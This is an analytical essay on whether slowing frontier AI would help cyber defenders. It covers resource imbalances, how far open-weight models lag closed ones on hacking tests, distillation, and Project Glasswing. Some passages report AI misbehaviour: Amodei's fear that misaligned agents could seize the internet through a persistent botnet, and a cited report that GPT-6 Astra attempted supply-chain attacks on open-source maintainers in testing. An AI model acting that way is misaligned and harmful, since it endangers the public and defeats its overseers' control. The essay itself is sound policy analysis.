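Defenders as a group may have more people and chips than attackers, but a criminal attacks one organisation at a time. Saxe described the imbalance to ChinaTalk as "very power-law": some financial firms have hundreds of security staff, while a regional hospital network may have one IT person and a colleague who has learned some security. He says the victims are often organisations like the hospital network. If there were 10,000 defenders and 500 criminals, defenders would outnumber criminals twenty to one. But if 9,000 of those defenders worked for a hundred large firms, the other 1,000 might have to cover 5,000 small organisations. A gang of five that attacked one of the small organisations would face, on average, a fifth of one defender's time.

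*The Dual-Use Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses who would benefit from AI defence. Even if defensive AI advances faster than offensive AI, small organisations, local governments and the volunteers who maintain open-source software may lack the tools, or the people to act on what the tools find.

Some of the large firms' advantages reach everyone else. When Google fixes Chrome, the hospital's browser gets the fix too. Lohn adds that defenders quickly share what they learn about new attacks, often automatically, whereas attackers who share their methods risk informing defenders. But Google can't fix the hospital's own settings. Saxe lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, including administration pages open to the internet, logins without a second step, and old software with known flaws. Closing these gaps rarely takes a frontier model, which supports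 his claim that use matters more than a lead. It does take someone with the time and authority to change systems that doctors are using.

Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, doubts that defenders can move quickly enough. He describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated a program that depends on something older than the iPhone. Attackers can use automated systems to turn published flaws into working attacks on tens of thousands of targets, without waiting for a committee's approval or next year's budget. Giving the airport an equally good model wouldn't shorten its approval process.

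Lohn thinks that if AI matched the best human experts and became widely available, small organisations could configure their systems as well as large companies do. They might even be harder to attack, because they have less to defend. But he cautions that expert AI might eventually get into any target, as the best human attackers are commonly thought to, unless defenders have fixed most of the flaws it could find. Small organisations would also need suitable tools, and Saxe concedes that vendors don't yet sell products that multiply defenders' labour in all the ways the models would allow. Until they do, a hospital with two IT staff could have unrestricted access to an excellent model but nobody with time to use it.

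## The view that a stronger frontier does not reliably help defenders

Several writers have argued, for different reasons, that attackers get new AI capabilities faster than defenders can turn them into protection. For example, a hospital with no time to use today's models may have no time to use next year's either, while its attackers have fewer systems to maintain and don't have to wait for a committee's approval. If these writers are right, slower AI progress might help defenders, though only some of them draw that conclusion.

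### Amodei's doubts about broad access

In July 2026, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the industry's open-weights letter. He agreed with much of the letter, but not with the idea that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more.

Amodei worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials. Defence would take years of practical work even in the best case, he wrote, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. A model could shorten the research, but people would still have to test, make and deliver the vaccine. Amodei wants developers to investigate such questions by testing models before release. Software may be a more hopeful case, since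 a vendor can send a fix to millions of computers in a day.

Amodei called for keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He did not conclude that training should stop, and he denied ever wanting a ban on open-weight models. He pointed out that stopping US businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Anthropic competes with free models and may gain from doubts about them, but the tests he proposes would cover its own models too.

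### Organisations that can't keep up

Google has used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed it before the faulty code reached the public. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call companies with such skill and money "leading-edge". They are more concerned about "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

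Like Zhuo and colleagues, Murphy and Stone think many organisations have escaped serious harm because skilled attackers had too little time to attack them. They add that some attackers feared arrest. A company could therefore neglect security for years and see no reason to spend more. AI eases the shortage of skilled labour and removes clues that investigators use, such as reused malware and an attacker's active hours. With AI, attackers can also turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack sooner, and find the machines that still have the flaw.

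The breach at Equifax, the American credit agency, shows how slowly even a large company can react. In March 2017 Equifax received a warning about a serious flaw in some open-source software, and its staff finished patching within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans in the 76 days before Equifax noticed. Equifax needed a complete list of the software it was running, as its own auditors had recommended years earlier. The flaw was already public, so the company didn't need a better model to discover it.

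Murphy and Stone use this to challenge a well-known 2019 result from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment in cyber conflict tends to favour the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. To see why, suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share *x* of them. The attacker can use the flaws it finds that the defender misses, which number 100 × *x*(1 − *x*) on average. If both sides find 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use 9. At 50% it can use 25, but at 90% it can again use only 9, and at 100% it can use none.

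People who expect AI to favour defence in the long run are often thinking of the far end of that curve. Murphy and Stone object that trailing-edge organisations won't move along it. If the defender still finds only 10% of the flaws while the attacker goes from finding 10% to 50%, the attacker has 45 usable flaws. At 90% the attacker has 81, so every improvement in the attacker's tools leaves such a defender worse off.

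Murphy and Stone argue from incentives and do not measure how much AI has increased attacks. Saxe observed that break-ins had not surged by mid-2026, which suggests that the effect may be slower than they expected. Their argument also gives only limited support to a halt in frontier training, because a company that takes five months to install a fix is already vulnerable to attackers with today's free models. A halt would spare it only the additional attacks that later models make possible. Murphy and Stone themselves recommend that organisations modernise their defences and that governments encourage them to.

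### The cost of running the best models

Even a well-run organisation may be unable to afford the newest model everywhere it is needed. CNAS points out that most automated security tools have historically required little computation, so defenders could run them across all their systems. The strongest AI may be too expensive to use that way, as human experts have always been.

A given level of capability gets cheaper over time, and the effect of a slowdown depends partly on whether defenders benefit from that. Suppose the hospital group with 400 systems can spend $40,000 a year on searches costing $1,000 each. It can search 40 systems this year and, if the price falls to $100, all 400 next year. But suppose that by then a new model, also costing $1,000 per search, finds flaws that the old one misses. The group can use the new model on only 40 systems, and attackers who have it can look for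 those flaws in the other 360. If the new model arrived a year later, the group could afford to search all its systems with the best available model for that year.

Defenders are often in a better position than the example suggests, because vendors can search widely used products for flaws on their customers' behalf. The cost problem is most serious for software and settings that only one organisation uses. CNAS recommends research that favours defence, better tests of AI's hacking abilities and stronger enforcement of export controls, among other things. It doesn't use its argument to call for a slowdown, and it considers the eventual balance between attackers and defenders "not predetermined".

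CNAS gives two other reasons why AI might favour attackers. The first is that AI could remove much of the labour from sophisticated operations, which used to take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Those demands help explain why cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The second is that reliability matters more to defenders. An agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's medication system may harm patients, whereas an attacker whose agent fails can usually try again. Defenders would probably gain more than attackers if developers used a slowdown to make existing models more reliable.

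### Calls to slow the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace development.

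They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

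The statement is mainly about losing control of AI, and it mentions defence only in a general reference to developing security measures. Some signatories wrote about misuse in their personal comments. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that AI agents had found and exploited flaws in real software in tests she works on, and that this could enable attacks at scale without proper safeguards. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected new models every couple of weeks that significantly increase the consequences of misuse, and worried that efforts to reduce the risks would not keep up. Carroll's comment comes closest to the view that defenders need more time.

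Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that security measures would be a good use of that time, because he thinks human security measures would be futile once AI systems were seriously improving themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, quotes this criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Soares's objection concerns a much more powerful attacker than a criminal with a downloaded model, and it does not show that more time to patch hospital software would be useless.

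By September some of the signatories wanted development to slow. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Amodei had also changed his position, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

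In that scenario the frontier model is itself the attacker, so the danger doesn't depend on anyone copying it or releasing its weights. Even so, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Pacing, as he describes it, gives companies time to align and safeguard their models while training continues. He expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones, so he seems to think defenders need the frontier to keep moving, though more slowly than it has been.

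Thompson rejects the safety case for a slowdown but gives a different reason to expect benefits from one. The overhangs he describes include capability that people and products have not yet absorbed, and slower improvement would give them time to catch up. He had argued earlier that much of Claude Opus 4.5's appeal came from changes to Claude Code, the software around the model. Such software can improve while the model stays the same. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Thompson about the dangers, also expects slightly slower progress in raw capability would lead to wider use and more sales.

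Thompson is concerned with the AI companies' business, but his point could apply to the hospital. During a slowdown, its two IT staff could spend a year learning to use one tool well instead of evaluating a replacement every few months. Attackers could also use that year to improve the software around their free models. The slowdown would help defenders more if they are slower to learn to use the tools they already have, as Murphy and Stone's account of trailing-edge organisations suggests.

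The case danielms makes for a halt depends on judging self-improving AI to be more dangerous than free models. Someone could agree and still think a halt would make life harder for the hospital. danielms also thinks the companies' internal systems are far ahead of open-weight models at AI research, and that the gap is probably widening. That strengthens the case for worrying about the frontier first, but weakens the claim that attackers soon get frontier capabilities.

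### Today's frontier as the attackers' next free model

That claim is important to the argument that slower progress helps defence. If open-weight models follow the frontier by a few months, a company that trains a better model for defenders also brings forward the day when attackers get a similar one. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says the general gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing. In a passage that Lambert quotes, Anthropic predicted when it announced Project Glasswing that capabilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, and if Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, that prediction was correct.

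A slowdown at the frontier could help defenders even if the lag before attackers get equivalent models stayed the same. Suppose a new generation of models appears at the frontier every three months, and attackers get a free equivalent six months later. Suppose also that a hospital needs 18 months from a generation's first appearance to prepare for the attacks it makes possible. The hospital is then exposed to each generation for 12 months, so at any time it is unprepared for four generations that attackers already have. If new generations came every six months instead, it would be unprepared for two. A software company that can prepare in four months would gain nothing from the slowdown, because it is ready before attackers get the free model at either speed.

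This assumes that free developers slow down when the frontier does, but they may keep their current pace. If they kept producing a generation every three months while the frontier slowed to one every six, they would close a six-month lag in a year. They could then overtake the frontier, and defenders would see each new generation no earlier than attackers did. Both the hospital and the software company would be worse off than without the slowdown. The hospital would eventually be unprepared for six generations at a time, and the software company would lose its head start and often be unprepared for at least one.

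Some people accept this reply but still want to stop AI progress. *We need a hardware moratorium now* puts the lag at a few months to a year and a half, depending on the measure. It concludes that only a hardware moratorium would work, because free developers need chips as much as anyone else.

Amodei's July statement gives some reason to expect free developers to slow down. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but that they can't build more powerful models than the US without US chips. If he is right about both, a slower frontier would give them less to copy, and a shortage of chips would make it harder to continue alone. Evidence about how free developers made their past gains, and about what happens when they lose access to the models they learn from, can help show whether he is right.

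## How far free models trail the frontier, and what keeps them rising

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and the best closed models have always beaten the best free ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for free models released between January and September 2025. Attackers seem to be getting frontier hacking skills sooner than they used to, but the lag varies with what testers measure and how they count.

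### Testing GLM-5.2

AISI set the models 70 short security problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve 18 of them, while 8 normally take an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts at each problem, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. Another free Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

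The lag was longer on AISI's simulated company networks. To take over one of them, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier of hacking.

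Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability, which may explain part of the longer lag. If a model completes each step 95% of the time and can't continue after a failure, it finishes all 32 steps in 19% of runs. At 97.5%, it finishes in 44% of runs. AISI can't tell whether the free models stalled because a particular step was too hard or because they are worse at planning and carrying out long tasks. It also gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. None of them has staff watching for intruders or any penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how either kind of model would do against a well-defended company.

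AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but attackers have budgets in money. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run GLM-5.2 for almost twice as long as Opus for the same money. In a Lyptus Research study described by The Decoder, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's token limit from two million to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. The same study put free models 5.7 months behind closed ones. For an attacker with a fixed budget, the lag may be somewhat shorter than AISI's comparison suggests, unless the free model is stuck at a step that no number of extra tokens will get it past.

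The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, along with the official fix for each. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can for each flaw. Points depend on how far the attack goes, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, scored 57%.

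CAISI tested these closed models with their developers' outer layer of filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. The four-month lag is therefore a lag in capability, and the public version of a closed model may do less than the model is capable of.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, and would give access only to selected security partners. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for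 delaying weights before. Z.ai's protections included screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work, but the company acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release.

Ament, Edelman and Barry note in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that the weights were public before the end of August. Z.ai's partners had a head start of about two weeks, while Project Glasswing's members had nearly five months.

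How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview depends on the task. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic quote CAISI's 17 September assessment that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own tests, it came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). They also found its safeguards weak.

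Z.ai and Anthropic both have commercial reasons to describe GLM-5.3 as powerful, but their results fit what CAISI found. CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview, and Z.ai measured 54% for GLM-5.3. The two organisations set up the test differently but got similar scores for GLM-5.2. A free model therefore seems to have nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. This is faster than it sounds, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether free models would repeat that jump.

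GLM-5.3 seems weaker at longer attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for a free model.

Another leading free model, Kimi K3, was much further behind. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI in July, it failed to run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its ExploitBench score in Z.ai's tests as 32%, which would put it between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. But Kimi K3 can apparently make progress on many flaws without completing the attack, so a criminal would get less from it than that score suggests. AISI had listed no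 test of the newer K3.1 Pro by late November.

### Why the estimates differ

In October, Epoch AI estimated that free models were six to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, which at first seems to contradict the quick arrival of GLM-5.3. The estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on an index that combines about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Mythos Preview, also from April (165). They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

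Much of the disagreement comes from the date from which the lag is counted. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so GLM-5.2, from June, is four months behind a model from February. Epoch AI counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Counted from its announcement in August, GLM-5.3 was about four or five months behind. Neither method is wrong, but under Epoch AI's the lag grows by a month every month until a better free model comes out, then drops suddenly.

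*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes between two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. All the lags above are backward-looking, because those can be measured, but defenders' head start lasts as long as the forward-looking gap. The two gaps are equal only if followers get from their current level to today's frontier as fast as the leaders did. The time to catch up can also vary with the skill being measured. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploit building within five months, but no free model had matched it on Epoch AI's broader hacking index after about six.

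The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months for general ability in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, but about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture. So the general lag seems to have grown slightly while AISI's hacking lag shrank. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's range for the free model Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from below the central score for GPT-5, released eight months earlier, to above the score for GPT-5.5, released three days later.

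Some tests also make free models look closer to the frontier than they are. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored at least 95% on three mathematics tests, but nearly every other model did too, so those tests can't show which is ahead. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that Z.ai could not have trained on. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one set of tests shouldn't be used to measure the whole history of the gap. The hacking figures may have some of these problems too, since ExploitBench is public.

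Even a perfectly measured lag is a poor guide to how much better the defenders' model is, because the gap also depends on how fast models improve. AISI tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its earlier estimate was eight months. If free models are eight months behind and the length doubles every eight months, closed models can handle tasks twice as long. If free models are only five and a half months behind but the length doubles every 4.7 months, closed models can handle tasks 2.25 times as long, so the defenders' advantage is slightly larger despite the shorter lag.

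### How far the frontier has moved since

By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 had scored 54%. ExploitBench therefore can no longer measure further progress at the frontier.

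Harder tests also show a large improvement over the previous generation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well the model and GPT-5.6 Sol find unreported flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17%, though neither solved any in the hardest category. On attacks with several stages, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

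AISI's simulated networks give the clearest view of the change. AISI reported that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. By December AISI had a much harder network, which was hardened against attack and had no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), AISI reports that both models took over this network without human help in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

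The December test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. But an attacker with a free model of this quality would face no safeguards either, and many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.

AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September. If free models take another four to seven months to catch up, they will reach its level between late January and late April 2027. This is a guess, because it projects the future gap from past measurements. GLM-5.3's trouble with longer attacks is a reason to expect free models to catch up later on that skill.

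### Where followers get their improvements

The argument against restraint assumes that free models would keep improving if the frontier stopped. Knowing what has made them improve so far helps test that assumption. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how developers with so much less computing power have stayed so close to the frontier. He considers three explanations: their own research, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs.

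Ho thinks training on outputs, or distillation, probably helps them most. He guesses that it lets a developer reach roughly the same broad ability with several times less computing power, though he doubts it makes up for a tenfold difference. It doesn't take much data. People have distilled the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models with about four billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Some skills transfer better than others. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but only 62% on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 72%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, still got 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science.

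This matters for hacking because Ho expects much bigger savings for a developer who wants only a narrow skill. A free model could therefore stay close to the frontier at building exploits while falling further behind at most other things. But distillation alone usually can't teach a model to reason through varied tasks, because the model needs a lot of trial and error of its own. Leading companies can also keep their best models away from anyone who wants to copy them.

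Copying methods is harder to stop, since knowing that something works encourages others to try it. Within months of OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers had their own, some trained with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. But followers still have to work out the details and train a model, and the leaders keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do research despite being able to copy.

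Of the three, only the followers' own research could take them past the frontier. It has produced useful techniques, such as DeepSeek's more efficient training methods. But experiments take computing power, and the leaders can pay for more experiments and hire many of the best people. Ho therefore doesn't expect followers to innovate faster than leaders.

### What GLM-5.3 suggests about dependence

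Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks, rewarding it for solving them. AI agents built many of the tasks, and a separate agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai wanted a model that was better at coding and at finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's ability to exploit those flaws also improved greatly, more than Z.ai had aimed for.

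This is some of the best evidence that free models could keep getting better at hacking without a stronger model to copy. An exploit either works or fails, so an automated test can supply the reward without an example from a stronger model. In an essay on Interconnects, Lambert similarly singles out coding as the area where he expects free models to stay close to the frontier, because there is plenty of public code to learn from and programs are easy to check automatically. In other areas, he expects them to be constantly catching up.

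The timing also suggests that followers don't need to copy the best hacking model directly. Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai probably couldn't collect its outputs in bulk, yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits by August. If direct copying were necessary, withholding the model should have delayed followers more.

But this doesn't show that Z.ai worked alone. It hasn't disclosed GLM-5.3's training data, which could have included outputs from publicly available closed models such as GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 may also owe some of its ability to distillation, which GLM-5.3 would have inherited. Ho says Anthropic had accused three companies of distilling Claude. Z.ai was not among them, but that doesn't rule out distillation. Even with no outputs to copy, Z.ai would have known from Mythos Preview that this level of hacking was possible.

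### If the leaders stopped or sped up

No one seems to have published an estimate of how fast free models would improve if frontier models stopped improving. Ho's essay comes closest, but he asks how followers keep up with leaders who are still moving. We can't tell from the historical record either, because the leaders have never stopped long enough to see what followers would do.

The three explanations suggest that followers might keep most of their speed after a halt until they caught up, because they could still copy the existing frontier models and methods. After that, they would have nothing more advanced to copy and would depend on their own research and chips. Free models might therefore close a six-month lag fairly quickly and then improve much more slowly. The slowdown would vary by skill. Their hacking might keep improving for some time through practice on tasks that a computer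 can grade, while a shortage of chips would do more to slow broader abilities that need larger models.

China has far fewer chips than the United States. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This supports Amodei's claim that Chinese developers would struggle to go beyond the American frontier on their own. Ho also thinks computing power is the main factor in who can compete, but he is less certain about the long run. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and China may eventually make enough of its own.

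Free models also improve only as long as companies keep releasing them, and companies change their minds about this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow at some point. Alibaba had also shown signs of preferring closed releases. If the strongest companies behind the frontier stopped publishing their weights, attackers could be left with older models even as those companies' own models kept improving.

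The lag could also grow if the leading companies keep advancing. Ho expects AI to speed up AI research, and the leaders can run more copies of better models than their competitors. In April 2026 he thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

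Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as analysing data and designing experiments. Mantell and Stewart report that no model did well enough to replace the staff, and that the leading closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, while free models struggled even with those. This is slight evidence that a follower relying on its own free model for research may get less help than a leader gets from its best internal one. Z.ai's use of agents to build training tasks shows that followers benefit from automation too, so the lag will grow only if the leaders benefit more.

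Suppose AI doubles the speed of research at the frontier but doesn't speed up followers' research. Followers would then need a year to match what the leaders achieve in the next six months, and defenders with access to the leaders' models would have a head start twice as long.

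## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them

A longer head start protects people only if defenders use it to remove flaws from the software they run. Someone has to find a flaw, then check whether it is real and how serious it is (triage). Developers write and test a fix, the vendor releases an update, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. A more capable model clearly helps with finding flaws, but if the later steps are what slow defenders down, it will mostly give them a longer list of flaws to fix.

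### More searching helps attackers first and defenders later

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this pattern might help people think about AI, because many uses of AI let each side do much more of what it already does.

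A defender's success depends on how many flaws it has already fixed. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. If the attacker finds 10% of them and the defender has already fixed a share *d*, the attacker can use 1,000 × 0.1 × (1 − *d*) flaws. That is 50 flaws if *d* is 50%, and 10 if *d* is 90%.

Ten flaws may still be enough, because an attacker sometimes needs only one. With *d* at 90%, an attacker who has found 100 flaws is almost certain to have at least one that works. At 99% the chance is still 63%, and at 99.9% it is about 10%. Defenders therefore get much of the benefit from the last few flaws they fix, unless the software has other protections that a single flaw can't get past.

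The share *d* depends on repair as well as discovery. If the defender finds 95% of the flaws but fixes only a fifth of those, *d* is 19% and the attacker has 81 usable flaws. At the same repair rate, a better model that finds 99% would leave 80. Keeping the old model and fixing two fifths of what it finds would leave 62.

The calculation also assumes that the two searches are independent, which may be wrong when both sides use AI. Similar models reading the same code could find mostly the same flaws. In the extreme case, the defender's model finds all 100 flaws that the attacker's finds, and the outcome depends on how quickly the defender fixes them. If both sides find the flaws on the same day, shortening repair from 30 days to five leaves the attacker five days to use them instead of 30.

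A defender who got the model 30 days before the attacker would have finished the repair in time. So when both sides find the same flaws, defenders need a lead roughly as long as the repair takes. For new code they may need no lead, since a vendor can check the code before anyone else sees it. Whether defenders need a lead of days or many months therefore depends on how much the models' discoveries overlap and how long repairs take.

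### What a better model finds

Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to use a lead this way. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

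The strongest evidence that the choice of model mattered comes from Mozilla. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, and Mozilla may have searched harder or used better tools around the model the second time.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says it is simply untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic has not released the details that would let others check. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, concluded that the model's seven-month jump ahead of the trend was in exploiting flaws, and that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

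Attackers need working exploits, while defenders can repair a flaw without one. The better-documented improvement, in building exploits, is therefore in a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders also benefit, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide what to fix first.

There is some evidence that other models find the same flaws. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, noticed several cases in Anthropic's public ledger where the fix seemed to predate Anthropic's report. It compares them with a case in which Aisle, the startup that works with widely available models, found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

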